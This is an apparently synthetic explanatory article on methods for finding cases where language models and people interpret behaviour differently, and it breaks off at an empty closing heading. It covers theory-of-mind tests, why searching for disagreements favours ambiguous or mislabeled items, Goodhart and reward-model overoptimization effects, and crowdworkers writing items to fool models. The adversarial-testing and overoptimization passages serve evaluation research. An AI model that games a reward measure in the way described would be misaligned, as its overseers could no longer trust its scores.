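# Searching for cases where AI models and people read the same behaviour differently

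## What it means for a model and a person to read behaviour differently

People work out what others want, believe and intend by watching what they do. Psychologists call this theory of mind. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do something similar when people ask them to weigh disputes, screen applications or moderate posts. Wu and Shi (2026) point out in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* that each of these tasks depends on inferring why somebody acted.

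A current model and a person will mostly agree on ordinary material. Researchers can find plenty of disagreements, but the real ones are hard to identify because many come from badly written questions or from questions on which people disagree among themselves. Several methods now exist for searching more systematically. Most were developed for language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and image recognition, so researchers need some care in applying their results to human behaviour.

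### The same answer and the same route

A *reading* is the goal, belief, intention or motive that an observer infers from behaviour. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) treat this inference as a function *f* that maps an observed action *A* to the mental state *M* behind it. When a person and a model observe the same action, we can compare whether they infer the same mental state (*M* = *M′*) and whether they use the same computation to infer it (*f* = *f′*).

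The false-belief task, the classic test in this field, shows why the difference matters. In the version Hu and colleagues describe, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table, and while she is out Anne puts it under the couch. A child who says Sally will look on the table, because she doesn't know the sandwich was moved, has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. The same answer from a model is weaker evidence, because its training text may contain many similar stories. Hu and colleagues draw an analogy to a multiplication program that only adds each problem it gets wrong, along with the correct product, to a lookup table, so its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply.

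Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They described a character who can open a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket, varied what he believed was inside each and which fruit he liked, and had GPT-4o predict his choice. Its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and costs. Then they moved the same logical structure to a film festival, with one screening in 5 minutes and another in 90. If GPT-4o had used the same computation in both settings, its predictions in one should have correlated almost perfectly with its predictions in the other. The correlation was 0.48 for the character's choices and 0.18 for inferences about what he liked. GPT-4o is now an old model, and we shouldn't assume these numbers hold for its successors, but the design is good because it can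 find a difference in *f* without needing people and the model to disagree on any particular story.

A thousand matching answers don't establish that *f* = *f′*, but one stable mismatch on a sound question is enough to show that the two differ somewhere. This assumes the mismatch wasn't just a slip by the model, as when a person who can multiply drops a digit.

Whether models and people differ also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing fraudulently and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the physician's moral character, but they attributed kinder motives to him. On a six-point scale, they rated his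 wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and his hostility 1.07 points lower. A test of character judgments alone would have missed these differences. Wu and Shi found that four recent Claude models also judged motives more charitably than people did.

The motive a model reports for someone's behaviour may not exactly match what the model has computed. Wu and Shi compared the ratings of a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, with what they could decode from its internal activity at the same moment. Hostility was weak in both. When the physician reported internally, duty scored 1.18 in the rating and 0.69 in the decoded activity, on a scale where 1 marks texts that state the motive outright. Nobody can make this comparison for most commercial models, because their internals are closed, so nearly all the evidence on disagreements concerns the readings that models report.

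### Dana takes the stairs

Dana comes into the lobby, sees Tom waiting at the lift, and takes the stairs. Is she avoiding him?

She may be avoiding him, but she may also like the exercise or find the lift slow. Careful people will reasonably give different answers, which makes this an *ambiguous item*. An *item* is one test case, made up of a piece of behaviour, a question about it and the possible answers. Suppose the *target model*, the one under test, answers that she is avoiding him, and a panel of five people votes three to two that she isn't. The model's disagreement with the human majority then means very little.

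With the added sentence "Dana has taken the stairs every day this month," habit explains her choice without involving Tom, and people should favour that reading. If most do, and the model still answers "avoidance" each time it is asked, the item shows a *genuine split*, meaning that the item is sound, people mostly agree on one reading, and the model reliably gives another.

If we instead add the sentence "The stairs are locked," Dana can't have taken them, so the story contradicts itself and no answer to the question is right. This is an *invalid item*, a category that also includes items with a missing fact, a broken question or a wrong reference answer.

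"People should favour it" is an assumption. People do infer habits from behaviour, along with beliefs, preferences, goals and intentions, as the participants did in *Theory of mind on demand*, but they are slow to do so. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) showed 264 people a map on which someone walked home by the same route either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. After eight trips, 86% still predicted that the walker would take the shortcut, against 94% after two. In a follow-up, people put the chance of the old route clearly below one half even after 20 repetitions, or about a month of working days. But once people in the eight-trip group learned that the walker had ignored the shortcut, 57% of them explained it in terms such as habit or routine. Dana's case looks more like this, since she has already made her choice, although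 the map study had no one in Tom's role. Habit is therefore a decent guess at how people would read her behaviour, but someone would need to ask them to confirm it.

### Five causes of a split

*Split* on its own means any item on which the target model's answer differs from the human reference answer. A split has five possible causes. The Dana story showed three of them, a genuine split, an ambiguous item and an invalid item. The model may also lose track of the story, or give a different answer when asked the same question again.

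Genuine splits, where the most common human reading differs from the model's, are harder to find than average differences between people and models. In the free-text part of Wu and Shi's work, 201 people explained why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet, and Gemma 4 12B completed a sentence about his reasons. People named a hostile motive in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version of the story, and the model did so in 0 to 1%. But most people didn't name hostility either, so the model's usual answer matched the majority's on that question. The figures for duty come closer to a genuine split. When the employee reported the matter internally, people most often named duty (over 70%, against 49% for concern for others), while the model most often named concern for others (87%, against 35% for duty).

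Ambiguity is common even in published tests with an answer key. *Jev-ToM* (2026), an evaluation built on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks, collected three human judgements on each of 249 questions. About one in eight questions (30) had no majority answer. On the other 219, the majority answer always matched the key. If a model disagrees with the key on one of the 30 questions without a majority, it does not clearly disagree with people.

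A *task-load failure* is a wrong answer that comes from length or from losing track of facts. An example would be an error on a version of the Dana story with eleven colleagues on four floors, where the sentence about her month of stairs comes forty lines before the question. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, measured this kind of effect with a text game in which objects move between containers while characters come and go, and the player decides whether to tell a teammate something, ask, or pass. Among models that had to answer without written reasoning, extra irrelevant events did little harm, but extra changes in what somebody knew or believed lowered accuracy. Models that reasoned first were also sensitive to the irrelevant events, apparently because the added text gave them more room to confuse themselves. The line between task-load failure and poor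 theory of mind is blurry, since losing track of a belief is arguably both. A workable check is to shorten the story and keep the relevant facts. If the error disappears, the model did not have a different reading of the character.

The remaining problem is that a model's answers vary between samples and over days. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put the same questions about moral responsibility to 19 model configurations ten times each. The typical configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. These were rating scales, so a move from 5 to 6 counts as a change, but a single sample is clearly weak evidence of what a model "thinks" about Dana. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), a commercial model's rate of giving to a partner it knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within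 days, though the model name stayed the same. Several controlled comparisons still pointed in the same direction after the drift. For the Dana item, this suggests testing whether the month of stairs changes the model's answer at all, and putting less weight on the percentage itself.

### What became of the hand-written tests

The best-known attempt to find such items by hand shows nearly all of these causes. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tasks. In one of his stories, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn that she can't see into. The model correctly completed the story with Sam believing that the bag held chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed one detail, making the bag out of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, yet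 the model put 95% of its probability on her believing that it was chocolate. The model also failed on seven more edits of this kind, including one in which Sam cannot read and another in which she filled the bag and wrote the label herself.

Ullman's demonstration was a strong reply to Kosinski, but it has problems as a set of genuine splits. Ullman also asked the model what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to find the transparent bag, and the model leaned towards popcorn, 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported chocolate for this question because the prompt contained a stray double space.

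*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested which missed inference in a story led models to the wrong answer. It used 14 stories with transparent containers, spelled out one missing step at a time, and sampled each model 20 times per story. GPT-4 began at about 20% correct. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story added that the character looks at the container, and to 90% when it added that she looks and recognises what is inside. With a control sentence in which she recognises what the label says, it reached only 27%. So GPT-4 could mostly work out the character's belief once it was given the fact that people usually recognise what they look at. GPT-3.5 reached 54% with the same help, so the same wrong answer probably had further causes in that model.

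Ullman had assumed how people would answer. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. The alterations were therefore not all "trivial for humans", although people still did better than the models, as Hu and colleagues note.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), a recent update, also lacks a human comparison. It rewrites Ullman's edits so that models could not have memorised them, and tests GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models now coped with a see-through box but did badly on two other edits, one in which a flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and one in which it lies *on* a suitcase instead of in it. The lack of a human comparison matters for the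 suitcase story. In Ullman's original, the returning character looks around the room. The rewrite drops that sentence but keeps the one stating that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so plenty of people might answer that he will look where he left the flower. Another rewritten item is broken because it states that Jake "is delighted to find" a box and then adds "True/False?". R1 went back and forth over whether the delight was a fact of the story or the claim it had to judge, and lost half the marks on the question.

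Better editing would fix some of these problems, but not the shortage of edits. Ullman deliberately published no generator for more of them, arguing that a later model could train on its output and pass without having learned anything general. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". Models also make real improvements. In Ackerman's game, models from before mid-2025 performed at chance when they had to answer without reasoning, and the newest ones match people at modelling what others know. A handful of edits aimed at the failures one author happened to think of describes one model for a few months, and making the stories harder adds demands that have little to do with other minds.

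### What a search needs

Researchers have used three alternatives to having one person write the items. In adversarial data collection, many people write items against a live model and keep trying until it fails. In edit-based searches, models propose *candidate edits* (small changes to an existing item, such as the sentence about Dana's month of stairs), and people judge the results. In optimisation, a program generates or alters items to increase a measure such as how strongly two models disagree.

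Automating the search requires a space of items, a score, and a source of human answers. The space might be a template with slots for who is at the lift, how many days Dana has taken the stairs, and whether she and Tom have quarrelled, or it might be every one-sentence addition to the original story. A narrow space returns only cases its designer had in mind, while a wide one includes many like the locked staircase.

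The score ranks the items. The crudest version gives a point whenever the target model's answer differs from the human one, so faulty items score as easily as good ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that the images that passed strict screens of this type were mostly mislabeled or showed several objects.

A program can produce thousands of versions of the Dana story in an afternoon, but paying a panel to read them all would be too expensive. Some searches therefore use an answer that follows from how the story was built (Sally last saw the sandwich on the table). Others use a model to predict what people would say, or show only a shortlist to real people at the end. The first option is cheap and exact for false-belief stories, though Strachan and colleagues' 757 participants didn't always give the answer the construction implies. It isn't available for the Dana story, because nothing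 in the way the story is built settles how many days of taking the stairs it takes to outweigh Tom's presence at the lift.

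## Why selecting for disagreement also selects for bad items

Suppose a search uses a crude score of one point per disagreement and keeps every item that scores at least one point, including the locked staircases and three-to-two votes. A short calculation gives the share of kept items that are worth having.

### How a search changes the mix

Call an item *bad* if it is ambiguous or invalid, and let *p* be the share of bad items among all candidates. The search keeps a share *c* of the bad items and a share *f* of all items. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a bad item survives into the chance that a survivor is bad, then gives:

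share of bad items among survivors = *pc*/*f*

Here *pc* is the fraction of all candidates that are bad and survive, and *f* is the fraction that survive. *Hard or Mislabeled?* applies the same identity to wrong labels in image collections.

The search raises the bad share above *p* whenever *c* is larger than *f*. If *g* is the share of good items that survive, then *f* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*g*, a weighted average of *c* and *g*. So *c* exceeds *f* exactly when it exceeds *g*, and the bad share rises whenever the search removes a larger share of the good items than of the bad ones. A search for disagreement will usually do this, because it removes items that people and the model answer alike, and most of those are good.

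Since *c* can't exceed 1, the bad share can't exceed *p*/*f*, so a search that keeps half its candidates can at most double the bad share. A search for rare splits keeps far fewer than half and can increase the share by much more.

A stricter screen does not raise the share of bad items if it removes good and bad items at the same rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows this in one replay of a screen that keeps photos a classifier gets wrong. When the classifier could choose among only 200 classes instead of 1,000, the survivors fell from 6.9% to 2.3% of the images, but the share of survivors with wrong labels changed only from 28% to 24%. The easier task had removed correctly and wrongly labelled photos from the surviving set at about the same rate, so *c* and *f* fell by similar proportions.

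### Ten thousand candidates

In an illustrative example, a program writes 10,000 versions of the Dana story. 300 are genuine splits, 1,000 are ambiguous, 200 are invalid, and the other 8,500 are *plain*, meaning sound items on which the model normally gives the human answer.

The search flags 90% of the genuine splits. It flags half of the ambiguous items, because the reference answer to an evenly divided question is close to random. It flags 80% of the invalid items. A capable model will nearly always contradict a wrong reference answer, but it may match the reference answer by chance when a story contradicts itself. The search also flags 1% of the plain items, because the model occasionally gets them wrong.

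| Type of item | Candidates | Chance of a flag | Flagged | Flagged after the model improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine split | 300 | 0.9 | 270 | 45 |
| Ambiguous | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Invalid | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 160 |
| Plain | 8,500 | 0.01 | 85 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,015 | 793 |

The search returns 1,015 items, of which 270, or 27%, are genuine splits. This is a useful improvement, since genuine splits were only 3% of the candidates. But bad items make up 65% of the results, compared with 12% of the candidates, which agrees with the identity (0.12 × 0.55 / 0.1015 = 0.65). Anyone who assumes all 1,015 items are places where the model misunderstands people will be wrong about nearly three in four.

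Asking the model again helps only a little. If repetition removes all 85 slips and nothing else, the genuine share rises from 27% to 29%. Bad items can remain because a model may answer a broken question the same way every time, so persistent failure is weak evidence that an item is sound. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested 66 classifiers on eight fresh views of the images that all of them had failed. They matched the label only 0.7% of the time, and most of those labels were wrong.

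### A better model makes the list worse

Now suppose the developer releases a better model. Only 50 genuine splits remain, and the other 250 have become plain items. The same search returns 793 items, of which 45, or about 6%, are genuine splits (last column of the table).

The search still catches 90% of the genuine splits, and it now concentrates them elevenfold instead of ninefold. The genuine share fell because the model's improvement removed genuine splits but left the bad items in place, since understanding Dana better doesn't correct a wrong reference answer. The better model might also learn to guess which way a divided panel leans. If it then disagreed on 40% of the ambiguous items instead of half, the genuine share would rise only to 6.5%. To get back to 27%, the search would have to let through about 37 bad items instead of 660.

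The same arithmetic explains why searches against weak models can look productive. With 3,000 genuine splits and the same bad items as before, 79% of the output would be genuine. A method that got good results against a weak model may not get them against a current one.

Evidence from image classification and language benchmarks is consistent with this. Across the 66 image classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, wrong labels account for 18% of the weakest model's mistakes and 42% of the most accurate model's. These figures show how large the effect can get, but they aren't independent support for the identity, because a model's error rate is the share of images that survive its screen. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) ranked about 19,000 benchmark questions by how often models contradicted the answer key. Of the top 200 questions, 73.5% had a wrong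 key when the ranking used all 114 models, and 91.5% did when it used only the ten most capable. Another strong model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the keys were wrong, so these percentages may partly reflect blind spots that strong models share.

Land and Bikel wanted to find wrong answer keys, so the ranking worked for them. Their preferred detector works even better, and 95% of the 200 items it ranked highest were mislabelled. It checks how agreement with the key changes as models get stronger. Agreement should rise on a hard but sound question and fall on a mislabelled one. But they note an exception, where weak models guess and strong models converge on the same plausible wrong answer. A genuine split between people and models would produce the same pattern if all strong models shared it. Model answers alone can't distinguish such a split from a wrong key, so somebody has to ask people.

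Careful checking beforehand reduces *p*, but the remaining bad items can still make up most of the failures. Three software engineers reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, often tests that rejected working solutions.

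Some of the selected items are still genuine. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question that at least one of several models missed in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or labels explained more than half of the failures. The other failures included a question about what "it" refers to in a sentence where stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested in early 2025 answered that "it" was the pen. People will have little trouble seeing that "it" was the coffee, so this was probably a genuine split, but developers had become used to dismissing such failures as noise.

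### The largest gap is partly luck

Many searches rank items by a measured gap instead of simply giving a point. For Dana, the gap might be how much more often the model answers "avoidance" than people do. Ranking by a gap creates a related problem, even if every item is sound.

If people in general are evenly divided on each of a thousand versions of the story, and the model always answers "avoidance", the true gap is 50 points every time. With five raters per version, the chance that all five reject avoidance is 1 in 32, so about 31 versions will show a gap of 100 points, as if people unanimously disagreed with the model. Those versions go to the top of the list by chance, without anyone having made a mistake.

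Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also applies to items. Let A be the item with the largest measured gap and B the item with the largest true gap. A's measured gap is at least as large as B's, and its true gap is no larger than B's, so A's measured gap overshoots its true gap by at least as much as B's does. If the measurements are unbiased, B's overshoot averages zero, because measurement error played no part in choosing B. A's overshoot therefore averages zero or more.

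The size of the overshoot depends on how different the items really are. With three equal options, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. This falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. The original article gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a faulty simulation in a correction to the article. The overshoot therefore shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the true values move apart, which matters for a search in which hundreds of versions of one story have nearly the same true gap.

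The AI safety literature files the same effect under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it *regressional Goodhart*. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If true gaps and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, then:

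expected true gap = measured gap × Var(true gaps) / (Var(true gaps) + Var(errors))

Suppose true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have a standard deviation of 20, which is roughly what six raters per item produce. True gaps then account for 100/500 of the variance in measured gaps, so an item with a measured gap of 60 points has an expected true gap of 12. With 25 raters, the errors shrink to about 10 points and the expected true gap rises to 30. If a better target model halves the spread of true gaps to 5 points, the expected true gap with six raters falls to 3.5. A better target model therefore makes a search less reliable, whether the search counts disagreements or ranks them.

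### Searching harder

The more candidates a search covers, the more the top item's measured gap tends to exceed its true gap. Among ten candidates with equal true gaps, the top one overshoots by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and among 10,000 by about 3.85. With 25 raters per item, the overshoot is 15 points in the small search and 39 in the large one. Errors that affect every item equally, such as those from a panel that is generally slow to suspect avoidance, don't add to this overshoot because they don't change which item ranks first.

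If the errors follow a bell curve, the selected item's expected true gap keeps rising as you search harder, but more slowly than its measured gap. Gao and colleagues found a different pattern when they had a language model produce many answers to a prompt. They used a small reward model, trained to imitate a larger one, to pick the best answer, and the larger model stood in for human judgement. As selection became stronger, the larger model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. Bell-shaped errors can't produce that fall, as they point out, so either the errors had a different shape or something else caused it.

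A search for splits can easily turn up errors with a different distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough relative to large true values, the measure and the goal become negatively related among the top scores. Suppose the model always answers "habit" on a plain item and 95% of people agree. If the survey form swaps the two answers, the data show a gap of 95 points. On a genuine split where 80% of people reject the model's reading, the gap is 80. A search that keeps every gap above 50 will include both items, but one that keeps only gaps above 90 will discard the genuine split and keep the item with the swapped answers.

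Optimisation can also create new faults. Manheim and Garrabrant use *extremal Goodhart* for cases where selection reaches a region in which the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. A program that adds mild facts about Dana's routine will mostly produce stories that people can interpret. With enough pressure to widen the gap, it may start producing contradictory or garbled stories, and answers to those no longer show how the reader interprets anyone's behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easier problem because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

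### Measuring again

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, in which analysts pull each estimate towards what they expected beforehand, as the formula above does, and choose the highest adjusted value. On average, the chosen option then does no worse than its adjusted estimate. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the distributions. In a search for splits, a random sample of candidates could supply rough ones, as long as the optimiser hasn't left the region the sample came from.

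Collecting new answers requires fewer assumptions. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish them from the rigged coins, but ten more would.

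Engstrom and colleagues examined a real case, ImageNet-v2, an image set built to match the ImageNet test set. Its builders had asked about ten people per image whether the label was right, and picked new images so that the rates of agreement would match. The new set looked slightly better than the old one by those ratings (73% against 71%). Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets to new annotators, 40 per image, and the new set scored lower, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They had also improved the screening of annotators, which probably explains why both figures rose but can't easily explain why the order reversed. The new images came from a pool of generally lower quality, so a high rating from ten people was more often luck. Models had scored 11.7 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of that gap unexplained.

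So if a search finds a version of the Dana story, the ratings that put it on the list shouldn't also serve as evidence of its gap. *Fresh raters*, people who had no part in writing or selecting the item, should answer it, and the target model should answer it again because its first answer may have been due to chance. New answers correct for chance in the score. They reveal an ambiguous item only if there are enough of them to show that people are divided, and they won't fix a survey form that still swaps the answers.

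### When the argument fails

If the search space contains no bad items, *p* is zero and so is *pc*/*f*, however strict the search. Some spaces come close. In the samples that Vendrow and colleagues checked, two of the three sets of program-generated logic puzzles had no bad questions in 200, and the third had nine. A set of questions about photographs had 352 in 600. These are minimum counts, because a faulty question that every model answered as expected would not have been inspected. Even a small edit can produce a bad item. In one reading-comprehension set, a worker tried to make a question unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

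A template for the Dana story could have a slot for the number of days she has taken the stairs and no slot for locked doors. That would exclude contradictions but still allow ambiguity, because some number of days will leave people divided.

A search can also lower *c* directly by penalising bad items, for instance by subtracting points when raters disagree with one another or by dropping stories that they call broken. AdVQA, a set of questions about images that all fooled models, seems to be such a case. *Hard or Mislabeled?* expected it to have more disputed answers than an ordinary set but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. AdVQA's builders had removed questions that annotators judged invalid, which is a plausible explanation, although the paper offered it only after seeing the result. But the penalty is itself a noisy measurement, so a search that rewards human agreement will favour ambiguous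 stories whose few raters happened to agree. Both the agreement and the gap therefore need to be measured again with new raters.

Finally, *c* can fall without any benefit, because a model that has seen a faulty answer key may reproduce it, and the bad item then disappears from the list of disagreements. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that its audit had judged almost impossible as written. In one, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the name of a parameter that the task never mentioned. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. A search using such a model would return fewer faulty items, but they would still be in the collection.

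Lenient scoring can hide bad items too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. That implies at least 10% of the tasks are broken but were still passed, some of them because the tests accept incomplete work. The equivalent for Dana is a badly worded question that the model and the panel happen to answer the same way. A search for disagreement will never return that question, so even if every item it does return is sound, that is little evidence about the quality of the rest.

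## People writing items against a live model

In adversarial data collection, people search for these cases by writing items against a live model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to collect language-inference items from crowdworkers over three rounds. They reported how many of the apparent model errors other people confirmed.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

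A writer receives a short passage and a target label, which is "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The writer then has to write a sentence that fits this label, given the passage, but that the model will label differently.

One item from the third round happens to involve interpreting behaviour. The passage was a news report about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during a game while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was "definitely correct", and the writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model labelled the sentence "neither".

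Writers immediately see the model's prediction and the probability it gave to each label. If the model is right, they try another sentence, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it is wrong, they stop and write a reason. The goose writer explained that people who chant a name must think they know it, and guessed that the word "believe" had made the statement look ambiguous to the system.

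Two other crowdworkers, the verifiers, then label the sentence. If both agree with the writer's label, as they did in the goose example, the item counts as a confirmed error. If only one agrees, a third verifier breaks the tie. If two verifiers agree on a different label, they overrule the writer, and the item can be used only for training. Nie and colleagues discarded items on which the verifiers could not agree.

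After each round they set aside some confirmed errors as test items, trained a new model on the remaining material and earlier datasets, and gave the writers that model to beat. The writers first faced BERT-Large, then in later rounds several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, with one copy chosen at random to answer each turn. Both are small models from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are outdated, but the checking figures are still useful.

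### How many errors survived checking

| Round | Model contradicted the writer | Verifiers confirmed the error | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |

The first two percentages are shares of all the examples in a round. Between rounds 1 and 2, confirmed errors fell by 56%, while unconfirmed ones fell by only 25%, from 11.4 to 8.5 per hundred examples. The earlier arithmetic for an improving model predicts this pattern.

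Besides facing a stronger model, writers in round 2 had twice as many tries and better pay. By a ninth try, a writer has probably run out of clear examples and may start writing ones that fit the label only loosely. Round 3 added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two rounds. These new texts don't explain the low share of confirmed errors, because the share was 47% on Wikipedia passages alone. We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the stronger model and how much from the extra tries.

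An unconfirmed error also has more than one possible cause. The writer may have made a mistake, or may have written an ambiguous item on which two verifiers happened to disagree with the writer. Nie and colleagues count overruled writers separately from cases without agreement, which helps a little in telling these causes apart, but an item that divides readers evenly can fall into either group.

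An item that divides people can also pass verification. Suppose people choose between two answers and a share *p* of them agree with the writer. If verifiers answer independently, an item wins at least two of three votes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), which is one half for an evenly divided item. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter rule. It kept an item if three checkers all gave the same label, and otherwise added two more checkers and required four of the five to agree. Under this rule, an item is kept with the writer's answer with probability *p*³ + 3*p*⁴(1 − *p*).

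| People who agree with the writer | Passes two out of three | Passes the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 60% | 65% | 37% |
| 80% | 90% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

The stricter rule removes more than half of the items that divide people evenly and would otherwise pass. It also loses about a quarter of the items that 80% of people read the same way.

Even unanimous verifiers don't settle every case. In another confirmed error from round 3, a man called Greg answers a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The writer proposed "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing" as definitely incorrect, and both verifiers agreed, but the model had called it correct. In conversation "some" usually suggests "not all", but anyone who gave all of it did give some of it, so a logician would side with the model. The item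 shows that the model and the three people applied different standards of strictness, not that the model misunderstood Greg.

Verifiers agreed about as well on the finished development and test items as annotators did on SNLI, an older, ordinary inference dataset. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 to 0.72 for these items and 0.70 for SNLI. But the items had already passed verification, so these figures don't measure how much people disagreed about the rest. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist reread all 3,200 development items and found that about 3% looked ambiguous and another 3% looked mislabelled. Seeing the official label first may make a reader more likely to accept it, however.

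### What the bonus rewards

Nie and colleagues paid writers a bonus when an item fooled the model and the verifiers confirmed it. This is better than paying for model failures alone, but it still gives writers a reason to prefer ambiguous items.

Suppose a writer has two ideas for items. The first is sound: 90% of people would answer it the same way, but it has only a 5% chance of fooling a strong model. The second is ambiguous: it divides people evenly, and the model contradicts the writer half the time. If an item needs two votes out of three, the sound idea earns the bonus about 5% of the time (0.05 × 0.97) and the ambiguous one 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Under the stricter rule, the ambiguous idea still earns it more than twice as often, 11% against 5%. Even writers who aren't cynical can be drawn towards ambiguous items once they notice which kind earns the bonus.

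Two features of existing designs discourage writers from submitting evenly divided items. The first is a target label set before the writer sees the model's answer. A writer who could choose the label afterwards would beat the model every time on an evenly divided item. The second is a record of each writer's work. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) discarded the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time, a rule that would exclude a writer who submitted only evenly divided questions.

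*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform where anyone could try to fool a model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own work as annotators on the platform. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 reading-comprehension questions and fooled the model 45 times, a count made before anyone verified the results. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success, and their success rate rose from zero to 61% over four sessions.

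Part of what the annotators learned was how the platform scored answers. It compared the words in the model's answer with the words in theirs, and the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for full ones. One question asked for the "full location" of a TV plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the annotators wanted the answer to include the mysterious island. Most people would accept the model's answer in conversation. Romero Diaz and colleagues admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural, and they suggest that platforms should score naturalness too. In the Dana example, the equivalent would be to ask for the *full* reason she took the stairs and mark the model down for giving only one reason.

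Williams and colleagues argue that writers also adapt to the model, because once it has trained on items about dates and ages, writers will have less success with them and will try something else. The share of items that depended on numbers fell over the three rounds, from 41% to 39% to 20%. But the first drop was tiny, and the second came when Nie and colleagues added new kinds of text. Numbers mattered in about 40% of the Wikipedia items and under 4% of the fiction items, so the new texts probably explain more of the fall than the writers' tactics do. "Debatable" items, often about opinions, became three times as common between the first round and the third, and Williams and colleagues point to the new texts as a reason for this too.

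A collection of this kind shows where one model fails on one set of texts. BERT-Large scored zero on the test items from round 1 because Nie and colleagues had kept only its errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, got 48% of the items right, where guessing would give 33%. Claiming that "AI models" misread a story therefore requires testing the story on other models as well.

### Twenty rounds, and a machine to help the writer

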